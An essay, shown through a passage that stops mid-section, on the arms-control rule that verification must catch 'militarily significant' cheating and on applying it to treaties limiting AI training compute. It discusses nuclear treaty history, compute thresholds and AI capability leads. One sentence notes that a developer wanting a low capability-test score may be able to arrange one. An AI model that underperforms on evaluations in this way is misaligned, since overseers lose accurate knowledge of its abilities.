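# The Militarily Significant Violation Criterion Applied to AI Agreements

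## The rule that verification must catch only cheating that matters

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For decades, American officials have considered an arms control verification system good enough if it would reveal any violation large enough to change the strategic balance, early enough for the other parties to respond. Arms controllers call such violations "militarily significant". The test allows smaller violations to go undetected.

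Researchers have since proposed treaties that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but no such treaty exists. Anyone who drafts one will have to decide how much secret AI work could go undetected without serious harm to the parties. Nuclear negotiators spent a long time on the same question about missiles.

### Nitze's definition and its four parts

The usual wording of this rule comes from Paul Nitze, the arms-control adviser who defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate in 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, the previous December. Nitze told the senators that if the other side goes past the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States must be able to detect this "in time to respond effectively", and so "deny the other side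 the benefit of the violation". *Senate Executive Report 111-6* quotes his explanation. It is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026.

That sentence packs in four conditions, and a verification system can fail on any one of them.

A forbidden missile is not necessarily useful. In a December 1987 speech, whose text appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviets might manage to hide some missiles. But he argued that they could not test them, train troops to fire them or maintain the bases they needed without American intelligence noticing, so the hidden missiles would not amount to a military capability. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which advantages matter. Writing in 1985 for SIPRI,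 the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass traced much of the American dispute over verification to a dispute over what nuclear weapons are for. Those who thought the weapons served only to deter a nuclear attack could accept quite large imbalances, since a country that can always retaliate has little to fear from a rival's extra warheads. Others could not accept such imbalances because they thought even a small lead could give a country political leverage.

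Someone must then estimate how much cheating would produce a significant military advantage, and the answer depends on what the parties already have. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, considered a proposed ban on making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. He put China's arsenal at 200 to 300 weapons and judged that secret material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance. In a country with no weapons, material for one or two would be alarming. Percentages can also make large quantities look negligible. Krass described a proposal to call such a ban adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production amounting, over ten years, to more than a tenth of the American stockpile. That one per cent a year was a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former defence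 secretary, thought that a president who called this adequate would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

Nitze's criterion requires detecting a militarily significant force, which is much easier than detecting each missile in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* separates collecting data from analyzing it, and both from the political judgement that follows, in which leaders decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation. Detection in Nitze's sense requires all three steps, because a government still arguing about what its photographs show cannot yet act on them.

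Response time is how long the other parties need, after detecting a violation, to deny the cheater the benefit. It depends heavily on what they have in reserve. Robert Gates, the defence secretary in 2010, assured the committee that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating under New START. His case rested only partly on inspections. He also argued that American submarines at sea would survive whatever Russia built, and that the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its own missiles and bombers. The committee also recalled that when the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little beyond publicising the evidence and preparing for possible biological attack in a war. A state can therefore come closer to meeting Nitze's standard without adding satellites, by preparing a faster or stronger response.

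According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Secretary of State James Baker qualified this rule during the 1992 hearings on the START treaty by saying that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This is sensible, since a patient cheater could otherwise build a large violation out of small ones.

The U.S. Senate committee had a different complaint, that Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence. The best verification persuades the other side not to cheat at all. Nitze had made this point himself in the 1987 speech, but his definition doesn't include it. A system that falls short of his standard could therefore still prevent violations, because a would-be cheater rarely knows how good the monitoring is.

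### Why nobody asked for perfect detection

UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, states that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary. One reason is cost. Having inspectors watch every chemical plant in the world around the clock would be enormously expensive and would reveal little more than declarations, data analysis and random visits.

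Intrusion is a harder constraint because each side must also accept inspections itself. Nitze said in 1987 that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal, would offer even the hope of a guarantee, but the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. Military services tend to object strongly to such intrusion. During the START negotiations, the American Joint Staff preferred to cover sea-launched cruise missiles in a separate political arrangement, outside the treaty, so that nobody would have to verify them.

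It is also difficult to prove that a country has no hidden weapons. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported what Nitze told the senators about the chance that some missiles lay hidden in the vast Soviet Union: "No verification regime could provide such assurance."

The arithmetic behind that remark is worth going through. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, has an example about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that the INF Treaty banned. Suppose that illegal launchers could be anywhere in 5 million square miles, and that each surveillance flight in effect searches a strip one mile wide and 1,000 miles long. A flight then has a 0.02 per cent chance of spotting any particular launcher. With *n* launchers in hiding and *F* flights, the chance of seeing at least one is roughly

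1 − (1 − 0.0002*n*)^*F*.

If there are 50 launchers, a number the analysts took from Senate hearings as an implicit threshold of significance, 229 flights have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. With five launchers, the same number of flights has only about a 20 per cent chance. The formula requires some 2,300 flights to reach 90 per cent against five launchers and about 11,500 against one, and no number of flights makes detection certain.

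A search that finds nothing is evidence mainly against large violations. The analysts supposed, for illustration, that an observer began by assigning a 5 per cent chance to 50 hidden launchers, 70 per cent to five, and 25 per cent to none. After 229 flights that find nothing, those figures become roughly 1, 69 and 31 per cent. The observer has learned almost nothing about the small force but can nearly rule out the large one, which is a good result if only the large one would matter.

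The example also shows why time needs its own condition, since a search that would eventually succeed can easily do so too late. If the cheater installs the 50 launchers steadily over a year and the monitors fly once a week, the monitors have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing one before the force is complete. These figures are for aircraft working alone, without tip-offs, and the same study argues that flights need prior information about where to look.

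American administrations disagreed over whether to call the standard "adequate" or "effective" verification. Reagan's officials preferred "effective" and wanted it to also cover violations that mattered only politically. The Congressional Research Service found the two much alike in practice, and Krass thought the difference was little more than semantic.

### Treaty limit, significance threshold and detection floor

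Discussions of verification often run together three quantities that have different sources. An invented treaty will keep them apart.

Suppose a treaty permits each side 500 missile launchers. This is the treaty limit, which negotiators choose. Suppose also that an excess of 50 launchers would let one side threaten the other's ability to retaliate, but a smaller excess would not. Fifty is then the significance threshold, the size of the smallest undetected violation that would matter. It depends on both sides' forces and fears rather than on anyone's direct choice. Finally, suppose satellites and inspectors together can reliably find an excess of 20 or more. Twenty is the detection floor, which depends on money, access and skill.

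A country with 510 launchers is in breach and will probably go undetected, but it gains little. At 530, the other parties will detect the violation before the military balance shifts. The country cannot reach 550, enough to shift the balance, without being detected. If monitoring were worse and could not detect an excess below 80 launchers, the country could exceed the limit by 60, gain a military advantage and remain undetected, even though the treaty text was the same.

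Detection must also come early enough for the other parties to respond. If the cheater builds five launchers a month, it takes six months to go from 20 extra launchers, where the others notice, to 50, where the violation becomes militarily significant. That is enough time for rivals who can respond in four months but not for rivals who need a year, however good their satellites are. The criterion is therefore met when the detection floor is below the significance threshold and detection leaves time to respond.

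Real thresholds and floors are less clear-cut than this. Detecting violations "reliably" requires choosing a confidence level, and Krass doubted that any choice is objectively correct. A nervous government may demand a 90 per cent chance of detection, while 30 per cent might be enough to deter a cheater who dreads exposure.

The three quantities can also move together. Negotiators often find a total ban easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single forbidden object proves a violation. UNIDIR counts this among the reasons for the INF Treaty's limit of zero. A ban therefore tends to lower the detection floor, but it may also lower the significance threshold. Ford points out that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a state with even a few would have a decisive advantage, so the threshold would be close to zero. A ban makes the criterion easier to meet only if it lowers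 the detection floor more than the significance threshold.

### Why AI proposals count chips and computation

Applying this rule to AI requires something to count, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. For the language models behind today's chatbots, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

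The operations run on specialised chips that differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two. In practice, a training run might get 40 per cent of the chips' full speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 would take about 290 days. A cheater with few chips can therefore compensate, up to a point, by training for longer, but this gives the other parties more time to notice.

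Proposals for international limits on AI mostly count compute and chips instead of capability, although people fear what a finished model could do, or what someone could do with it. The reasons are mainly practical. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and by then its owner can copy it like any other file. Test results depend on the testers' skill, and a developer who wants a low score may be able to arrange one. Rival states would also have to let each other's inspectors handle their best models, which is an acute form of the old problem of intrusive inspection.

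Compute is easier to measure and track. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins. The chips are physical objects, a few companies make the most advanced ones, and 10,000 H100s need a building and more than ten megawatts of electricity.

Nuclear negotiators made similar compromises. In the START talks, the two sides agreed to count each type of heavy bomber as carrying a fixed number of cruise missiles, regardless of how many a given aircraft actually carried. Nitze defended the rule by arguing that it made verification simpler. This kind of compromise is more awkward for AI because a bomber's capacity stays roughly constant, while algorithmic progress (better methods and data) keeps lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

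The word "significant" also needs a somewhat broader meaning for AI agreements, which might be meant to prevent either a shift in military power or an accident that harms everyone, including the cheater. The law of treaties has a broader concept, "material breach". Edward Ifft, writing for the arms-control commission Deep Cuts, contrasts this kind of breach, which affects the purpose of the agreement, with technical violations such as late reports and mistaken declarations. For AI, a significant violation is best understood as one large enough either to change the strategic balance or to cause the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent.

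Governments already use compute thresholds, but only in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both laws allow larger runs but attach duties to them, such as reporting and publishing safety plans. No agreement between countries caps training compute, though international caps have been proposed, one as low as 10^24 FLOP. A government that suspects another of hiding a training run can rely only on its monitoring and whatever response it has prepared, because it lacks the legal powers that a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has over a company.

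## How nuclear treaties decided what counted as significant cheating

Officials have rarely said in public how large a nuclear violation would have to be to matter. The debates over two treaties came closest to an answer. In the INF Treaty debate, the figure was 50 missiles. Two decades later, American officials argued that even large-scale Russian cheating on New START would have little effect. Both judgements depended mostly on the weapons each side could still legally keep.

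### Fifty hidden missiles

The SS-20 prompted the INF talks because it carried three warheads and could hit Western Europe from Soviet soil. The threshold of 50 in the Office of Technology Assessment's search calculation came from the 1988 Senate hearings, and some accounts credit it to Nitze.

The analysts applied the figure to launchers, and a launcher can fire more than one missile. Hafemeister lists 654 SS-20 missiles and 509 launchers among the weapons the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. At that ratio, 50 hidden launchers would come with about 64 missiles. The Pentagon assumed at least one reload per launcher, according to a newspaper clipping in the CIA file that contains Nitze's 1987 speech. On that assumption, 50 launchers would come with at least 100 missiles, so the choice of unit could double the threshold.

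Fifty hidden SS-20s would have equalled just under 8 per cent of the number destroyed, and they could have carried 150 warheads. The Soviet Union had far more warheads that the treaty did not cover. In the 1987 speech, Nitze described a proposed limit of 4,900 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles as a cut of slightly more than half, which implies that the Soviet Union then had about 10,000. The hidden SS-20s would have added 1.5 per cent to that total. NATO would still have had about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after removing its own INF missiles.

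One newspaper critic complained that the treaty was pointless because the Soviets could aim some of their SS-25s, intercontinental missiles the treaty did not cover, at the SS-20s' old targets. This may be a fair criticism of the treaty's value, but it also weakens the case for worrying about hidden SS-20s. A government that can legally threaten the same cities with another missile gains little by keeping a forbidden one.

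By this reasoning, the threshold might have been several hundred missiles. The treaty's purpose probably explains the lower figure. NATO governments had sought the treaty because the SS-20s created an imbalance in the weapons aimed at Europe, and a hidden force of 50 could have revived worries about that imbalance without changing the global balance.

The threshold soon proved hard to apply because American agencies did not agree on how many SS-20s existed. The Soviets declared about 650. According to the clippings, the CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 and then raised their figure to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates was 13 times the supposed threshold. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, used the higher estimates to charge that the Soviets were concealing between 165 and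 300 missiles, several times the threshold for a significant violation.

Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, answered that the CIA's lower estimate supported the Soviet declaration. Like Nitze, he also pointed out that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, which would therefore soon lose their military value. On this view, the significance of a hidden force depends on how many of its missiles would still work, and that number falls every year. The argument is good for the long run but weaker for the first year or two, when the missiles would be nearly as reliable as before and the crews would still remember their training.

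The Office of Technology Assessment also tried to assign a dollar value to the harm from cheating. It warned that figures from almost nothing to almost infinity could be credibly defended. For illustration, it assumed that each illegal missile would cost the United States $500 million if undiscovered and $200 million if discovered, because the United States could counter a missile it knew about. Fifty missiles would then cost $25 billion if hidden and $10 billion if found. This scheme has no threshold, because the first missile does as much harm as the fiftieth. A threshold of 50 missiles makes sense only if something changes at around that number, such as a rival's ability to retaliate or an ally's confidence.

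### Why American officials thought Russia would gain little by cheating

New START, signed in April 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Gates thought American forces could withstand Russian cheating. Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator, testified in *The New START Treaty* that they could withstand even large-scale cheating. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, made the same claim.

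The United States planned to keep 14 missile submarines, and an attacker who does not know where a submarine is cannot destroy it by building more warheads. Bombers on alert can take off before an attack arrives. Land-based missiles are more vulnerable because they sit in silos at known locations. The United States planned to keep up to 420 of them, each with a single warhead. Assigning two warheads to each silo would take 840, and the treaty already allowed Russia 1,550. Extra warheads would mostly be aimed at silos that Russia could already hit. Gates accordingly told the U.S. Senate committee that cheating would affect the survival of these missiles "only marginally".

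*A Contentious New START* (Manzo 2010), a survey of the debate, separates two protections in the administration's argument. The passive one is that US submarines would survive without any US action, so Russia would still face devastating retaliation even with 50 to 100 extra warheads. The active one is that the United States could "upload" stored warheads, because it planned to load its missiles with fewer than they could carry. Fifty to 100 warheads would have been 3 to 6 per cent of the treaty limit, a smaller share than 50 SS-20s had been of theirs, but Miller's claim also covered much larger numbers.

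When General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, agreed with a State Department report that Russian cheating would have little effect, Senator John McCain asked, "what's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton then clarified that cheating would have an effect, but that the United States was in a good position and would detect any significant cheating (The Washington Times, 2010).

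A better answer to McCain is that a limit can be valuable even when a small excess over it is harmless, because the limit keeps the excess small. Chilton told the Senate committee that without a treaty the United States would have to guess at Russia's forces and would probably build too little or too much. In a letter that the Associated Press (2010) obtained, Gates warned that any Russian cheating could also do political damage by endangering the treaty, future agreements and cooperation on other matters.

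The critics had a stronger argument about breakout, a rapid move beyond treaty limits, open or secret, meant to succeed before others can respond. McCain imagined a crisis in which Russia suddenly had two or three times as many nuclear weapons as the United States. Russia would use stored warheads and mobile missiles for such a move, and the Senate committee admitted that both would be hard to count. The new treaty had also dropped permanent American monitoring at Russia's Votkinsk missile factory and made most exchanges of missile-test data discretionary. It cut the maximum number of inspections from 28 a year to 18, although there were also only half as many sites to inspect. Former officials Eric Edelman and Robert Joseph wrote that the treaty might well be unverifiable.

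The committee replied that breakout would take a lot of manufacturing. Russia had been building submarines and mobile missiles slowly for 15 years, and it had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. If its forces fell below the limits, as the committee expected, Russia could also legally and openly build more missiles and leave room on them for extra warheads, as the United States planned to do. It would then have little reason to hide a missile programme.

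This seems right as far as secrecy goes. To triple its permitted force, Russia would have needed about 3,100 extra warheads and the means to deliver them, which is too much to prepare in a few unmonitored buildings. But the committee's reply did not settle a different objection from the nuclear strategist Keith Payne. He argued that every administration since the 1960s had wanted nuclear forces that could devastate an attacker in retaliation and were also flexible enough to reassure allies and deter smaller attacks. Cheating could damage these other purposes even if it left American retaliation intact. Manzo thinks Payne misread Miller, who was describing the effect of cheating, not the only purpose of the American arsenal. Still, he grants that the administration never made clear what criteria, apart from retaliation, it would use to judge a violation.

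The American upload capacity reassured senators because it would let the United States respond quickly to Russian cheating. Russian negotiators disliked it because the United States could use the same warheads for a breakout of its own. The committee acknowledged that Russia might improve its own reserves in response. Both sides would then be better able to commit a violation as well as to punish one.

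Gates's judgement applied to the forces that the United States and Russia had in 2010 and expected to have for the next decade. Now that New START has expired, the negotiators of any successor treaty would have to make a new judgement.

### Smaller arsenals leave less room for cheating

At the height of the Cold War, each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads. If one had hidden an extra 5 or 10 per cent, the other would still have had plenty left to retaliate with. If each side had 500 warheads, hiding the same percentage would be far more dangerous, even though it would amount to only 25 to 50 warheads.

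A simple model shows why. Let *S* be the number of warheads that a country expects to have left after a surprise attack by its rival's permitted forces. Let *R* be the number it must have left in order to deter the attack, and let *d* be the number of additional warheads it would lose for each warhead that the rival has hidden. The smallest hidden force that would undermine deterrence is then

(*S* − *R*) / *d*.

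Suppose that half of each country's arsenal would survive an attack, that 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter, and that each warhead a rival hides would destroy one more of the survivors. If each country has 30,000 warheads, it expects 15,000 to survive, so the significance threshold is 14,800 hidden warheads. A rival that hides 10 per cent, or 3,000 warheads, reaches only a fifth of that threshold. If each country has 500 warheads, 250 survive and the threshold is 50. Hiding 10 per cent then reaches the threshold, and hiding 5 per cent reaches half of it.

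These numbers are invented, and real losses would not rise so evenly, but the model helps clarify what the officials and their critics disagreed about. Miller and Gates were in effect arguing that *d* was close to zero, because hidden warheads cannot destroy submarines that nobody can find. When *d* is close to zero, the threshold is very large, even for a small arsenal. If someone later learned to track submarines, *d* would rise and the threshold would fall, even if neither side had built or hidden any more warheads.

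Payne wanted a larger *R*. In the 500-warhead example, raising *R* from 200 to 230 surviving warheads cuts the threshold from 50 to 20. In the 30,000-warhead example, the same change reduces it only from 14,800 to 14,770. Disputes about what deterrence requires therefore matter much more as arsenals shrink.

Such requirements also change. In July 2009 General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that he would be very concerned if the United States had fewer than about 800 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty signed nine months later allowed 700, and Cartwright supported it. The Senate committee attributed part of the change to new counting rules. Chilton told senators that the military had also done much more analysis in the meantime.

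The speed of the response matters when a cheater wants to intimidate a rival rather than launch a surprise attack. The cheater then has to reveal the extra weapons, or at least hint at them, and the rival can start responding. If a country with 500 warheads can load another 100 before the cheater gets what it wants, the threshold in the example rises from 50 to 150. Gates relied on this reasoning in his letter when he discussed uploading as a response to a Russian attempt to gain political advantage. The extra 100 warheads do not help against a surprise attack, where only the forces that survive the first hours count.

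In general, the significance threshold rises with the size of the permitted forces, how well they would survive an attack, and how quickly the other side can respond. Because the threshold depends on both countries, one cannot determine it by studying the forbidden weapon alone. Fifty SS-20s mattered much less when the Soviet Union had about 10,000 other warheads on long-range missiles than they would have if both sides had already agreed to keep only a few hundred.

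High limits are easy to verify in Nitze's sense but restrain very little, which leaves negotiators with an awkward choice. Nitze remarked in 1976 that the limits in SALT, the strategic arms talks of that decade, were so high that there was little to gain by cheating. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was an extreme case and had no verification system of its own. According to the Senate committee, one reason was the belief that the treaty merely wrote down reductions both governments had already decided to make, so neither would want to cheat. A treaty that requires deep cuts needs much better monitoring, because it gives the parties more reason to cheat and lowers the threshold for a significant violation.

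### The case for caring about small violations

Some officials rejected this approach. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Reagan, wanted verification that could detect any violation. One worry was that small breaches accumulate. Another was that a government may commit a minor breach to see whether anyone objects. A breach can also be evidence of a government's intentions, and lying about something small gives the other side reason to doubt its word on larger matters.

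The Krasnoyarsk radar is the classic example of a clear violation whose military significance was disputed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union built a large one deep in Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists both the radar and the SS-25 missile as serious and militarily significant violations. Hafemeister, reviewing the same record after the Cold War, agreed that the radar clearly violated the treaty but judged that it had no military significance as a means of shooting down American missiles. The Senate committee thought the Soviets had probably chosen the site to save money. If so, the critics were right that the violation was deliberate but wrong about the motive. The Soviet Union eventually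 admitted the violation and abandoned the radar.

A less famous case gives the critics better support. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a shorter-range type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. The United States learned only from this announcement that East Germany had any. The Soviets had transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect, and had not declared them. That was more than the 50 missiles that had worried senators, though the SS-23 was a less powerful type.

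The American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. But the Warsaw Pact was falling apart by 1990, and the president's later report to Congress still found that the treaty had strengthened Western security. According to Hafemeister, American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that the United States operated jointly with West Germany. The 72 missiles mattered little to the military balance but were good evidence about Soviet honesty, and Nitze's criterion leaves out that kind of evidence.

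Adelman's standard is impractical because complicated treaties produce breaches all the time. Over the 15 years of the first START treaty, the commission that handled disputes issued 55 agreements, 40 joint statements and 60 other formal statements. Most of the disputes were about things like where weapons could be kept and how to destroy them. Some involved Russian weapons that both sides knew no longer worked, but that Russia had not dismantled by the expensive method the treaty required. The United States avoided the same expense by leaving retired bombers in the Arizona desert and still counting them as part of its force. According to Gottemoeller, Russia stayed within the treaty's central limits throughout, so a government that treated every such breach as disqualifying would have had to give up a treaty that was achieving its main purpose.

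A demand to catch every violation also leads to false accusations, because it pushes analysts to draw conclusions from inadequate measurements. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, correcting for differences between the rock at the Soviet test site and in Nevada. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation. But the correction was much too small, which made the Soviet tests look bigger than they were. After American scientists took direct measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge.

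Perfect detection is also hard to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete test ban in 1963, partly because they could not settle how many inspections a year would be enough.

Under Nitze's criterion, governments can still object to every violation they find, however small. The criterion is a test of whether a verification system is good enough to justify signing a treaty. Gottemoeller told senators that New START's monitoring should also reveal lesser breaches that could become dangerous if nobody noticed them, much as Baker had said of START in 1992. Gates promised to raise any sign of cheating with Russia immediately. Such complaints often work. In the early years of the INF Treaty, the Soviets moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in a way the treaty prohibited, and notified the Americans of each trip. They changed the practice after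 discussions in the treaty's Special Verification Commission.

The same commission failed to resolve a violation that Russia repeatedly denied. From 2013 the Obama administration raised concerns that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, and the dispute came to centre on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States said had a prohibited range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the commission met in November 2016 without making progress and again in December 2017, by which time the United States had only begun to consider military responses. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Adelman's side can fairly cite this case, since the treaty collapsed without any agreement that the new missile had shifted the strategic balance. But the United States had detected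 the missile years earlier, and a stricter standard of detection would not have helped it decide how to respond.

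## What an AI violation would have to achieve to be significant

Whether an AI violation is significant depends on the purpose of the agreement, just as fifty hidden SS-20s worried senators because of what NATO wanted from the INF Treaty. An AI agreement might only give each side warning of the other's large training runs. It might cap training to preserve a balance between rivals. Or it might halt AI progress everywhere so that nobody builds superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people at every cognitive task).

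### Warning, balance and halt

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through an example of a warning agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors watch it. The agreement would not limit the size of the models, so a violation would consist of hiding a run above the threshold, which would gain the cheater time.

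Suppose a rival needs four months to match a new model once it learns of the project. If the other side declares a three-month run on the first day, the rival catches up one month after the run ends. If the other side hides the run and the rival finds out two months after it ends, the rival catches up six months after the run ends, so concealment adds five months to the lead.

Daley argues that states would want a warning agreement only if neither side expected a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A state that expected its own lead to be decisive would refuse to sign, because warning would help only the state that was behind. A warning agreement can therefore probably exist only while the threshold for a significant violation is fairly high. If leads later became more valuable, the threshold would fall and the leader would have less reason to stay in the agreement.

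A cap would restrain both sides directly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting itself alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. If a cap is meant to preserve the balance between the two sides, a violation is significant when it creates this disadvantage. If both sides exceeded the cap by the same amount, the balance would remain even if the treaty collapsed.

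For both of these agreements, how significant a violation is depends on the other side's capability. A secret model could be alarming to a rival that has nothing like it but harmless to one that has something better.

Under a halt meant to prevent superintelligence, a violation would be significant if it produced even one superintelligent model, whoever built it and however good everyone else's models were. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They fear that a superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Because a violation anywhere could have that result, the halt would have to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six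 months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Even under a halt, not every breach is significant. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the ban but use less compute than went into training many of the models that the proposal would leave in service. The significance threshold is the amount of compute at which training starts to produce a superintelligence, or something that leads quickly to one. Nobody knows what that amount is, which is a good reason to set the treaty limit well below any plausible guess.

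A rule's text may not show which kind of significance applies. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattack. If the parties fear each other's attacks, a breach matters only to the extent that the model's abilities exceed the other side's defences. If they fear that terrorists will get hold of the model, how it compares with those defences hardly matters.

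### What a lead of six months is worth

Analysts usually express a lead in AI in months, but its significance depends on how much better the leader's models are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a widely used way of measuring this difference. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

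If horizons double every *D* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies the leader's horizon by

2^(*L*/*D*).

With *D* at 3.6, a six-month lead would let a violator's model handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as a rival's model could. If the violator's model could handle 27-hour tasks, the rival's could handle tasks of eight or nine hours. A three-month lead gives a factor of 1.8, and a year's lead gives a factor of ten.

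A lead of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and equates this lag to a 1.74-fold difference in task length. That figure fits a task length that doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a 2.3-fold difference. A treaty that defined a significant violation as a six-month lead would therefore allow a wider gap in ability whenever progress sped up.

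The threefold figure is more reliable than the time horizons it is based on. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more allowance for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, so a six-month lead is still worth a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would affect both sides' models and mostly cancel out.

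Longer tasks in METR's tests may not mean more useful work. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons for real work doubled only every 7.2 months, half METR's pace, a six-month lead would mean horizons 1.8 times as long.

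Leads of a few months already exist. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first matched the scores of today's best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is American, so the American lead over China is roughly 93 days. This estimate is rough because companies in either country may have better unreleased models.

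Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its developer released its weights a month earlier. Ordinary product releases evidently shift leads by weeks, so a secret run that shifted the balance by a few weeks would not stand out. A violation that gained three months would be harder to dismiss, because it would roughly double the American lead if an American lab committed it and roughly erase that lead if a Chinese lab did.

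When the rival is obeying a cap, the violator's lead is better measured by how long the rival would take to catch up after abandoning its own restraint. That time depends on the chips and researchers the rival has kept ready. A lead stated simply in months is a poor measure here, because a rival that keeps obeying the cap never catches up.

### Cyberattack as a test case

A defence ministry would care less about task lengths than about what a model could do to an enemy. Cyberattack is a good case because models' capabilities jumped suddenly in 2026, and outsiders studied the jump closely.

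In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The tests mostly measured exploit development, turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack.

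Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may be due more to spending than to the model's skill. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

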